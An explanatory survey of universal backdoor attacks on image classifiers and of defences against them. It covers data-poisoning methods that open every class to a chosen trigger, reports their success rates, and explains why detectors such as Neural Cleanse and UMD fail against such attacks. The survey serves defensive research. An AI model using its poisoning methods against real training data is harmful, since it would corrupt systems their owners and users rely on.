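# Defences against universal backdoors in image classifiers

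## What a universal backdoor is, and what a defender can inspect

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the classifier that makes it return a wrong label that suits an attacker whenever a picture contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary pictures, the classifier works as its owner expects. In the most studied kind of backdoor, the wrong label is always the same. A universal backdoor has a separate trigger for every label, so the attacker can make the classifier give any picture any label. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* that most defences assume a single attacked label, and it is unclear how much of their protection carries over to universal backdoors.

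### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which pass pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a table of numbers called weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function. The values that a picture produces in the hidden layers, the layers before the last, are its latent representation. The last layer turns them into one probability per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

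Training means finding good weights. The trainer supplies pictures $x_i$ with known labels $z_i$, and an algorithm adjusts the weights $\Theta$ in small steps to shrink the total error:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for picture $i$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows with the distance between that output and the label. The formula is the same whether the label is correct or false. An attacker can therefore add poisoned images to the training data, each with a trigger and (in most attacks) a label chosen by the attacker. Weights that reproduce the false labels then have a lower total loss than weights that do not, so the training algorithm moves towards them.

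The standard historical example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that labelled 99.5% of its test digits correctly. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied a random share of the training images, lit the pixel in the copies, changed their labels and trained the same network again. In one version, each digit's label moved up by one, so a 3 with the bright pixel was labelled as a 4. The retrained network gave the attacker's chosen label on more than 99% of test images with the trigger. The researchers also plotted the filters in the first layer (small grids of weights that respond to local patterns), and some appeared to detect only the trigger.

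That attack succeeded with about a tenth of the training set poisoned. Later attacks need far fewer poisoned images. Wang and colleagues poisoned 100 (0.2%) of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a backdoor with one target label succeeded 87.8% of the time. When they spread the hundred images over ten target labels, the success rate was 43.8%. Backdoors with many targets are harder for a network to learn, which helps explain why defenders paid them less attention.

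A buyer normally tests a model on pictures held back from training, but this does not reveal the backdoor because those pictures contain no trigger to activate it. Gu and colleagues measured an average error of 0.50% on clean digits for the honest network and 0.48% for the backdoored one. They also backdoored a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, while the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. It also classified a real stop sign near their office, with a real Post-it note on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

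The averages slightly understate how noticeable the attack is. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a buyer could notice if she had a version of the model without the backdoor to compare. But in the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, she has only a target accuracy, taken from experience, a simpler model of her own or a contract. Backdoors that reach every class can affect clean accuracy even less. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) trained a standard network on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. The network reached 68.49% accuracy when trained on clean data, and versions with their backdoor reached between 68.51% and 69.78%.

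### Four kinds of backdoor

The ten-digit classifier is enough to tell the kinds apart. Take a picture of a 3.

In an all-to-one backdoor there is one trigger and one target, for instance 7. Add the bright pixel to the 3 and the answer is 7; add it to an 8 and the answer is again 7. (What Gu and colleagues call a single-target attack is narrower, since it sends only one chosen digit to one other digit.)

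An all-to-all backdoor also has a single trigger, but the predicted class depends on the image's true class. The usual rule maps class $y$ to class $(y+1) \bmod 10$, so the model classifies the 3 as a 4, the 8 as a 9 and the 9 as a 0. All ten labels are targets, but the attacker cannot make the model classify this 3 as a 7.

A universal backdoor lets an attacker make a classifier assign any input to any class he chooses. In a digit classifier, for example, there are ten triggers, one per digit. Adding the trigger for 7 to an image of a 3 makes the model classify it as a 7, and adding the trigger for 0 makes it classify the same image as a 0. The attacker can decide which trigger to use long after training has ended. Schneider and colleagues, who showed that poisoning 0.15% of ImageNet-1K is enough to create such a backdoor, call the attack many-to-many. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use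 the term "universal backdoor" in the same sense in *IU*. Schneider and colleagues also say they were the first to study universal backdoors, but that is true at most for attackers who can only tamper with the data. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) had already described an attack in which the attacker optimises the triggers and the model together and can choose any target class for any input.

An untargeted backdoor causes mistakes without aiming for a particular label. The attacker gives the poisoned images random labels, hoping the model will classify a 3 with the trigger as anything but a 3. Gu and colleagues did this to their traffic-sign detector, and its accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. They drew the random labels only from the incorrect ones. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the attack with labels drawn from all classes, so with ten classes about one poisoned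 image in ten keeps its correct label.

| Kind (ten classes) | Triggers | Target labels | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 1 | 1 | The attacker, once, before training |
| All-to-all | 1 | 10 | The attacker sets the rule before training; the picture's own class then decides |
| Universal | 10 | 10 | The attacker, for each picture, by picking a trigger |
| Untargeted | 1 | None fixed; the false labels spread over all 10 | Nobody |

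All-to-all, universal and untargeted backdoors are called multi-target backdoors because their poisoned images carry many different labels. They may not be equally hard to detect. Wang and colleagues argue that an attack with a separate trigger for each target amounts to several all-to-one attacks, so some existing defences still detect it, whereas an attack with one trigger for many targets evades them. By that reasoning, a universal backdoor should be the easier of the two to detect. But Schneider and colleagues build their triggers so that similar classes share parts of a pattern, and triggers that overlap in this way may not amount to separate attacks.

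### What "universal" refers to

This literature uses "universal" for largely unrelated things. A universal backdoor is universal over classes, while a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is universal over images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one very small change, added to most natural pictures, makes a given classifier get them wrong. This weakness exists even though no attacker has tampered with the classifier's training. A targeted UAP pushes pictures towards one chosen class, so it looks much like a backdoor trigger, and some defenders make use of this resemblance.

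Universal litmus patterns (ULPs) are universal in the sense that one set can be used to test many networks. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) took the name from UAPs, but ULPs are test images, optimised so that a second classifier can predict from a network's outputs on them whether the network has a backdoor. Each backdoor in the paper's experiments sent one class to one other class, so the name does not imply that ULPs detect universal backdoors.

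Some designers call a defence universal because it is meant to work against every attack. Hou and colleagues use the word this way for FLARE, which they tested on 22 attacks. Their formal definitions cover all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted backdoors, but not a family of triggers with one per class.

Some older papers use "universal backdoor" in a different sense. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean a trigger that sends pictures of any class to a single target class. This is an all-to-one backdoor, so a good detection rate for it is no evidence about how well a defence detects attacks that can target every class.

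### What the defender holds

A company that trains its own classifier on pictures from outside has the training set, so it can practise dataset purification, which means finding the poisoned images and removing or restoring them before training the final model. It can also change the training procedure to reduce their effect. Hou and colleagues assume that this defender has full control of training and no knowledge of the attack; some other purification methods also require a set of pictures known to be clean. These defences all depend on the poison being in the data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of attacks in which someone edits the weights of a finished model directly, and a clean training set does not protect against them.

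Many organisations never see the training set, because they buy or download a finished model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give this as the reason why TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, concentrated on inspecting models after training. Several families of defence fit this position:

- Trigger inversion searches the model for the smallest pattern that sends pictures to a given class.
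- UAP-based detection, as in *Universal Soldier* (2023), starts the search from a targeted perturbation.
- Litmus patterns probe the model with a few optimised images.
- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights themselves.
- Model repair changes the weights to remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

A defender said to have "only the model" usually has something more. Shen and colleagues allow the defender fewer than twenty clean pictures per class. Kolouri and colleagues need no clean pictures to test a model, but they first had to train hundreds of clean and backdoored networks and learn the patterns from them.

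Someone who uses a classifier through a web service may see only the images that go in and the labels that come out. Their remaining defence is to screen incoming images for triggers while the system runs. Shen and colleagues note that this method requires a triggered image to be present. It therefore can't detect a backdoor before the attacker uses it, as a scan of the model can.

The company with the training set can always defend from the weaker positions too, since it can train the model, scan it and then watch its inputs. The web user cannot get the access that the stronger positions require. This makes it risky to compare success figures across positions, because a defender who purifies a dataset has the poisoned images among her data, while one who scans a model has none.

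### How researchers score attacks and defences

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that are poisoned. If 100 out of 50,000 are poisoned, the rate is 0.2%. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly, so 9,950 correct out of 10,000 is 99.5%. A defence that removes a backdoor can also lower clean accuracy, so papers usually report both effects.

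Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that get the answer the attacker wants. If 970 of 1,000 triggered digits come out as 7 when 7 is the target, it is 97%. For a universal backdoor Schneider and colleagues compute the rate $\mathrm{ASR}_y$ for each class $y$ and take the mean over the set of classes $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \mathrm{ASR}_y$$

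A high mean success rate can hide a class that the attacker cannot reach. If nine of the ten digit triggers always work and the tenth never does, the mean is still 90%. With 2,000 poisoned images, the ImageNet attack had a mean of 81.0% and a median of 98.0%, but it never worked for at least one class. Triggers that do nothing also score above zero, because Lin and colleagues count every clean test image, including those already in the target class. On a perfectly accurate ten-class model, ten such triggers would average about 10%. With a thousand classes, the average would be 0.1%.

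Detectors need other measures. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake. If 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, a detector that flags 90 of them and 990 of the 9,900 clean images has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Despite these seemingly good rates, eleven out of twelve flagged images are clean, because clean images are so much more common.

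Both rates change with the threshold at which the detector raises a flag. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, so a detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. If two poisoned images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the poisoned image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. The calculation is the same when the items are whole models, as with litmus patterns.

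A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little use in practice. Schneider and colleagues tested STRIP, which superimposes other images on a suspect image and checks whether the label stays the same, against two versions of their backdoor. The AUROC was 0.879 for small patch triggers and 0.687 for triggers blended across the whole image. At a false positive rate of 10%, STRIP missed 39% of the patched images and 68% of the blended ones. Applying it at that rate to a training set the size of ImageNet-1K would mean discarding roughly 128,000 clean images.

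## How a few poisoned images can open every class to attack

An attacker targeting a single class usually poisons hundreds of images. Repeating that for every class would be hard to hide. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, so poisoning 200 images for each would take 200,000 images, nearly 16% of the training set. Schneider and colleagues estimate that this direct approach needs more than 10%. Their own attack poisoned 2,000 images, two per class, or about 0.16% of the set, and its triggers made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 80.1% of the time.

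An outsider could plausibly poison a share that small. Many image datasets are collected from the web, and Schneider and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could tamper with more than 0.15% of the samples in such datasets.

### How classes reinforce each other

Two examples are normally too few for a network to learn a new pattern. The attack overcomes this by giving similar classes similar triggers. Schneider and colleagues take a public classifier and find thirty features of its latent representation that separate the classes well. Each class gets a thirty-bit code, in which each bit records whether the class's pictures lie above or below the average on one feature. The trigger displays the code, for example as a small grid of black and white squares. Two breeds of terrier would get nearly the same grid, while the grids for a terrier and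 a lorry would differ in many squares.

If the classes split evenly on every feature, any complete trigger appears in only two of the 2,000 poisoned images, but each square is white in about a thousand of them and black in the rest. Each square represents one feature, and its colour always shows which side of that feature the class is on. Once a network has learned from 999 classes how the squares relate to the labels, it has little left to learn about the thousandth. Random codes would not have this effect, because learning 999 of them would not help the network predict the next.

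The paper calls the effect inter-class poison transferability. For two sets of classes $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ with no member in common, the definition is:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathbf{A}} \mathrm{ASR}_a \uparrow \;\Longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{|\mathbf{B}|}\sum_{b \in \mathbf{B}} \mathrm{ASR}_b \uparrow$$

In words, raising the mean attack success rate on the classes in $\mathbf{A}$ also raises it on the classes in $\mathbf{B}$.

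Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-1K. They put one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. As that number increased, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. When they repeated the test with random patterns, adding poisoned images to the 900 classes made no difference to the success rate on the 100.

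The heavily poisoned group can be much smaller than 900 classes. The researchers kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images and shrank the group. The attack's success rate on the lightly poisoned classes was 72.77% when the group held 90% of the classes, with about five poisoned images each, and 67.72% when it held 10%, with about 45 each. A dataset's owner therefore cannot protect a valuable class just by checking most of the images with its label, because a single missed poisoned image may be enough if other classes contain many.

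### Success rates on a thousand classes and more

The attack has two versions. The patch version puts the grid in a corner, covering 3.8% of the picture. The blended version spreads the code over the whole picture as a faint tint. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a random grid of the same size, either as a patch or blended. All the models in the table below are ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network.

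| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

At 2,000 images the blended attack had barely begun to work, since even useless triggers would score about 0.1%.

At 8,000 images, the random patches did better than the coded ones. Schneider and colleagues explain that thirty bits are too few to give every class its own code, and an attacker cannot target just one of two classes that share a trigger. Even with 5,000 poisoned images, the attack failed on at least one class.

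The network also learned the two kinds of patch at different points in training. It learned the random patches only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit, so it learned that backdoor either completely or hardly at all. A trainer who stops early to prevent overfitting could avoid it by accident. The network learned the coded patches gradually, along with its ordinary task, so stopping early enough to prevent that backdoor would also reduce clean accuracy considerably.

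On larger datasets the gap between coded and random patches became much wider. Schneider and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 and increased the number of classes:

| Classes | Training images | Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | Coded patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
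| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

According to the abstract, the attack can control models with up to 6,000 classes at a poisoning rate of 0.15%. The evidence for this is the last row, where the attack succeeded slightly less than half the time. With a thousand classes, two poisoned images per class had given a success rate of 80.1%. The larger experiment used a deeper network, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the same thirty bits also had to separate six times as many classes, which probably explains part of the drop.

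Schneider and colleagues trained all these models from scratch. They leave open how well the attack works when someone fine-tunes a large pre-trained model on poisoned data. They also acknowledge that their triggers are visible, so a filter on the training data might catch them.

### What a fainter trigger costs

Fainter triggers generally need more poisoned images. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate the trade-off for a much simpler case, with two classes, one target and normally distributed data. If a model's internal features stay fixed during training, the strength $\alpha$ of the weakest trigger that works scales with the poisoned share $\pi$ as $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, it scales as $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$. Halving the trigger's strength therefore requires four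 times the poisoned share in the first case and sixteen times in the second. Models that adapt are still more vulnerable, because a weaker trigger worked on them at every poisoned share the researchers tried. These formulas do not carry over directly to a thousand linked triggers, but they fit the general pattern in the ImageNet figures, where the blended attack with 5,000 images did slightly worse than the patch attack with 2,000.

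Lin and colleagues tried to make universal triggers faint without using more poison. Their attack, IU, starts from the same kind of class codes and links classes with similar codes. A small auxiliary network then produces a noise pattern for each class, using the links to coordinate the patterns for similar classes. They train this network to produce noise that fools a clean public classifier while staying below a set visibility limit.

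The main measure of visibility is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as the change to the picture shrinks. The blended triggers score about 19 and IU's default triggers score 30, so IU's mean squared change to a pixel is roughly a twelfth as large. On another measure, designed to follow human judgements of similarity, IU's triggers are only slightly better, at 0.280 against 0.297 (lower is better).

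On ResNet-18, IU succeeded 72.0% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, 85.8% at 0.39% and 93.8% at 0.62%. Lin and colleagues compare these figures only with the blended version of the earlier attack, which succeeded 0.4% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate. The patch version succeeded more often than IU at all three rates, but IU came fairly close with a much less conspicuous trigger.

The abstract gives a higher figure, a success rate of "up to 91.3%" under poisoning rates "as low as 0.16%", but the paper's tables report 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. An appendix table lists the figure directly, and the table on defences implies it, since fine-tuning lowers the success rate by 5.8 points to 85.5%. The main results give 93.8% for the same poisoning rate, perhaps from a different training run. The correct figure for 0.16% is 72.0%.

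IU's success also depends on the victim's network. With 0.16% of the training images poisoned, its success rate was 79.35% on ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, but only 5.10% on a vision transformer, which divides a picture into tiles and relates them to one another. With 0.62% poisoned, the rate on the transformer rose to 75.37%. Lin and colleagues optimised the triggers on a ResNet, and they attribute the gap to the different features that the two kinds of network use. The triggers closely resemble targeted UAPs because their noise is optimised to fool a clean classifier, so some of the success on similar networks might not depend on poisoning.

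The best evidence for transfer between classes in IU is that removing the links cut success from 91.3% to 15.13% at the default visibility. (The table's caption gives a poisoning rate of 0.062%, which would be fewer than one image per class and must be a misprint for 0.62%.) With stronger, more visible noise, removing the links cut success only from 93.1% to 83.9%. Too many links also lowered success, apparently because the triggers of unlike classes interfered with one another.

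To explain this, Lin and colleagues measure how far a trigger moves the average picture towards its target, relative to each of the other 999 classes. They divide the mean of these margins by their standard deviation. The ratio averaged 2.7 without links and 6.2 with them. It is at best a rough guide to the attack's success, because a bound they derive puts success above 99.99% for any class with a ratio of 6.2, but measured success averaged 91.3%.

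Transfer between classes helps less when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, IU succeeded only 23.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or eight images per class. It needed a rate of 0.62%, or 31 images per class, to reach the 72.0% it had achieved on ImageNet-1K with two per class. Lin and colleagues attribute this to having too few triggers to reinforce one another. CIFAR-10's images are also much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

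### Triggers that share nothing

An attacker can also reach every class by keeping the triggers apart. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each class its own small block of the picture and one of the three colour channels. On ImageNet100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, a block covers 0.22% of the picture. The triggers are very faint, at about 40 decibels. The researchers argue that an invisible trigger stops working when it is moved, so a network can learn many triggers without interference.

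SFIBA succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs, and ImageNet100, where it used pre-trained models. But it needed far more poison than the ImageNet-1K attacks, between 2.5% and 3% of the training data, or 150 images per class on CIFAR-10. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but one would expect an attack to need hundreds of images per class when poisoning one class does not help it attack another.

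Separation also has to be thorough. Yin and colleagues reran One-to-N, an older attack that uses the same patch at different strengths for different targets. It succeeded about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but between 10% and 12% on ImageNet100.

They also write that the attack by Schneider and colleagues requires precise knowledge of the victim's model and is hard to apply to small pictures with few classes. Experiments weaken both criticisms. In those with 2,000 or more classes, the attackers took their codes from a public model whose design was quite different from the victim's. When Yin and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 94.5% of the time on one network and 100% on another.

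False labels can also reveal the poisoning, so an attacker may want to avoid them. *FFCBA* (2025) describes attacks that target all classes while keeping the correct labels on the poisoned images.

### One trigger with better-chosen targets

A network can respond to a universal trigger by recognising the trigger alone, but to respond to an all-to-all trigger, it must also recognise what the picture shows and then give a different answer.

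Wang and colleagues study all-to-X attacks, in which one trigger sends the classes to X different targets. They make these attacks easier by choosing the targets more carefully. Earlier attackers used the next class on the list or a random one. Wang and colleagues sort the classes into X groups of similar ones, then give each group a target as far from it as possible in a network's latent representation. With two targets on CIFAR-10, their method sends both cats and dogs to "truck". The network can then treat cats and dogs alike, and their features are unlikely to be confused with those of trucks.

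The attack's success rate was higher than with the older mappings by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim model. When the researchers chose the targets using a different network or training algorithm, the success rate changed by at most 3.3 points.

Most of the improvement comes from attacks with fewer targets than classes. On CIFAR-100, the average gain was 25.8 points with ten targets but only 5.7 with a hundred. In a full all-to-all attack, every class is its own group, so grouping can't help and only choosing distant targets might. The evidence for choosing distant targets is also weaker. Across random all-to-all mappings on CIFAR-10, the correlation between distance and success was 0.416, which Wang and colleagues describe as not statistically significant.

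Even with good mappings, these attacks need more poisoned images than universal ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, neither the old mappings nor the new ones produced a working backdoor. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so that rate amounts to two or three poisoned images per class, about the number that the coded patches needed on ImageNet-1K.

### What the defender has to find

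Wang and colleagues consider separate triggers easier to defend against, based on a comparison with One-to-N on CIFAR-10 with at most ten targets. One defence kept One-to-N's success rate below 40%, while a ten-target attack with a single trigger still succeeded 72.5% of the time. The comparison did not include triggers with shared parts. Separate triggers are not always easy to stop, since Yin and colleagues report that SFIBA withstood five defences.

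The two kinds of attack also differ in how many triggers they put in the training data. Suppose 2,000 images in ImageNet-1K are poisoned. In an all-to-all attack, they all carry the same trigger, so a defender who identifies it can find and delete every one. A universal attack with coded patches uses about a thousand related triggers, each on about two images. Identifying one trigger lets the defender delete only those two, and the network still learns from the rest how the squares relate to the classes.

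## Searching each class for a trigger, and why the comparison fails when all classes are attacked

A defender who has only the finished model can use it to work out what a trigger would look like. A backdoor reduces how much of a picture has to change before the classifier assigns it to the target class. Making a clean digit classifier label nearly every digit as a 7 requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the classifier has a backdoor for 7, changing a few pixels is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors, and later researchers routinely compare their own methods with it.

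### How Neural Cleanse finds one attacked class

The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled pictures. She picks a class $t$ and looks for a trigger that sends pictures of all other classes there. The trigger has two parts. A pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the picture keeps its own pixel, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two blend:

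$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. An optimiser then adjusts the mask and the pattern to solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),\, t\right) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term falls as the classifier assigns more of the clean pictures $X$ to class $t$. In the second term, the mask's size $|m|$ is the sum of its values, so an opaque four-by-four square has size 16. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs so that the classifier assigns more than 99% of the pictures to class $t$.

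The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes $s_t$. Each class gets an anomaly index:

$$I_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The second condition is there because an unusually large mask only means the class is hard to reach.

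Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this search on six models, each with one attacked class. Every attacked model had a class with an index above 3, while no class in the matching clean models reached 2. On MNIST, the attacker's trigger was a white square of size 16, and the search recovered one of size 12 in the same place.

The method raises false alarms even in this favourable setting. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) later tested it on 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, and it flagged 13.

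### What happens to the index when every class has a trigger

Three invented sets of mask sizes for a ten-class model show how the comparison breaks down:

| Attacked classes | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20, 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 107 | 100.5 | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| Five | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103 | 60.5 | 40.5 | 0.7 |
| Ten | 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 22 | 20 | 1 | 1.35 |

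In the first row, the mask for the attacked class is 80.5 below the median. Dividing by $1.4826 \times 2.5$ gives an index of about 21.7, far above the threshold. In the last row, the smallest masks are only 2 below the median, and dividing by $1.4826 \times 1$ gives 1.35. Neural Cleanse therefore labels this model clean, although an attacker can make it assign any picture to any class with a trigger of about 20 pixels.

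The search succeeds in all three rows because it finds a tiny trigger for every attacked class. The comparison fails because its baseline is the median trigger size across the same model's classes. Once half the classes are attacked, that median no longer describes a clean class.

Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are clean, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden would not put many backdoors into one model. They also tested how many attacked classes their method can handle by giving more and more classes their own triggers. Detection worked with up to 3 of the 10 MNIST digits attacked, 8 of 43 German traffic signs, 24 of 65 people in a small face dataset and 375 of 1,283 in a large one. These limits are between 19% and 37% of the classes, well short of half, probably because the mask sizes of real clean classes vary much more than the invented sizes do.

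On three of the four datasets, the models could learn a trigger for every class with no loss of clean accuracy. These models effectively had universal backdoors, though nobody used that term for them until years later.

The researchers' fallback is to inspect the recovered triggers by eye. This could work for bright squares, which the search reproduced well even when many traffic signs were attacked. It is less promising for triggers that faintly cover the whole picture, such as the blended and IU triggers. A mask of only 0.05 on every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture has a size of about 2,500, over four times that of an opaque 24-by-24 patch. The search may then find no small mask. Detection also failed with ordinary squares larger than 14 by 14 on the traffic signs, which are 32 pixels wide.

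### An all-to-all trigger may leave nothing small to find

An all-to-all backdoor defeats Neural Cleanse in a different way. Suppose the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one. When the defender searches for a trigger into class 4, she uses pictures of all nine other digits and requires the model to classify nearly all of them as 4. The attacker's trigger does this only for the 3s, about a ninth of the pictures. The optimiser has to find another pattern for the rest, and that pattern may be as large as it would be in a clean model.

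A universal backdoor can make all ten masks small, while an all-to-all backdoor can leave all ten at their normal size. A defender who knew the usual mask sizes of clean models would notice the universal backdoor but could still miss the all-to-all one.

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 against all-to-all attacks that paired source and target classes at random. It flagged 30% of the backdoored models and 40% of the clean ones, so a flag was no evidence of an attack.

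### Comparing pairs of classes

The natural remedy is to search for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes. If the defender uses only pictures of 3s and looks for a pattern that turns them into 4s, the attacker's trigger again meets that requirement. Wang, Yao and colleagues had already suggested this method for triggers that work on only some source classes, and it found a backdoor from one source digit to one target digit.

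Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs of source and target class. An all-to-all backdoor attacks all ten classes but only ten of these pairs, one per source, so the defender again has a clean majority, the other 80 pairs, for comparison.

Comparing the mask sizes of class pairs directly still produces false alarms, because some pairs have small triggers even in clean models. Researchers call these intrinsic backdoors. When Xiang and colleagues ran an ordinary outlier test on these mask sizes, it flagged every backdoored CIFAR-10 model in the experiment, but also all ten clean ones.

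Their method, UMD, therefore checks whether a trigger found for one pair of classes also works for other pairs. Suppose the defender has found a trigger for pair $a$, say from 3 to 4, and adds it to pictures from the source class of another pair $b$, say from 8 to 9. The transferability $T_{ab}$ is the share of those pictures that the model assigns to $b$'s target. If the attacker used one trigger for both pairs, the recovered trigger should make the model label 3s as 4s and 8s as 9s. There is no reason to expect the trigger for an intrinsic backdoor from 3 to 4 to make the model label 8s as 9s.

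UMD starts with two pairs that transfer well to each other and adds further pairs one at a time, never using the same source class twice. It keeps the group whose members transfer well among themselves and poorly to pairs outside. Only then does it look at sizes. With $C$ for the chosen group and $s_a$ for the trigger size of pair $a$, the score is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{median}_{a \in C}(1/s_a) - \mathrm{median}_{a \notin C}(1/s_a)}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}_{a \notin C}(1/s_a)}$$

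The reciprocals are large when the triggers are small. UMD reports a backdoor if $r$ exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of pairs outside the group, since the largest of many random values will often look extreme. For 80 outside pairs and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is about 3.2.

In an invented all-to-all example, the ten attacked pairs have triggers of size about 20 and the other 80 have triggers of size about 100. The median reciprocal is 0.05 for the attacked pairs and 0.01 for the others. If the MAD of the reciprocals for the other pairs is 0.002, $r$ is about 13.5 and UMD reports the attack.

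The experiments agree with this reasoning. They covered CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Method | Clean models flagged | All-to-one detected | All-to-all detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | UMD | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Traffic signs | Neural Cleanse | 10% | 85% | 35% |
| Traffic signs | UMD | 10% | 95% | 100% |
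| Imagenette | Neural Cleanse | 10% | 85% | 15% |
| Imagenette | UMD | 20% | 90% | 100% |

Each attack figure rests on only ten or twenty models, but the gap between UMD and the older methods on all-to-all attacks is too wide to be an accident. K-Arm, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, was the strongest of the older methods, but it detected only 45% of the all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. UMD needed only 10 to 20 clean images per class. In the all-to-all models it detected, it also identified 98% of the attacked class pairs on CIFAR-10 and 65% on Imagenette.

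A universal backdoor takes away UMD's advantage. The trigger for 7 turns every other digit into a 7, so it attacks nine pairs, and the ten triggers together attack all 90. Whatever group UMD chooses, the pairs outside it are attacked too. If all the triggers are about 20 in size, both medians are about 0.05 and $r$ is close to zero. Xiang and colleagues define the attacks they set out to detect as having one trigger and at most one target per source class, which excludes universal backdoors.

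An extension of the method was tested on models with three triggers, each with its own target. It picks out five groups instead of one and compares each with the pairs that belong to none. Over ten models, it found 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two groups. This is a good result, but three targets on CIFAR-10 affect only 27 pairs and leave 63 clean. With ten targets, there are no clean pairs to use for the comparison.

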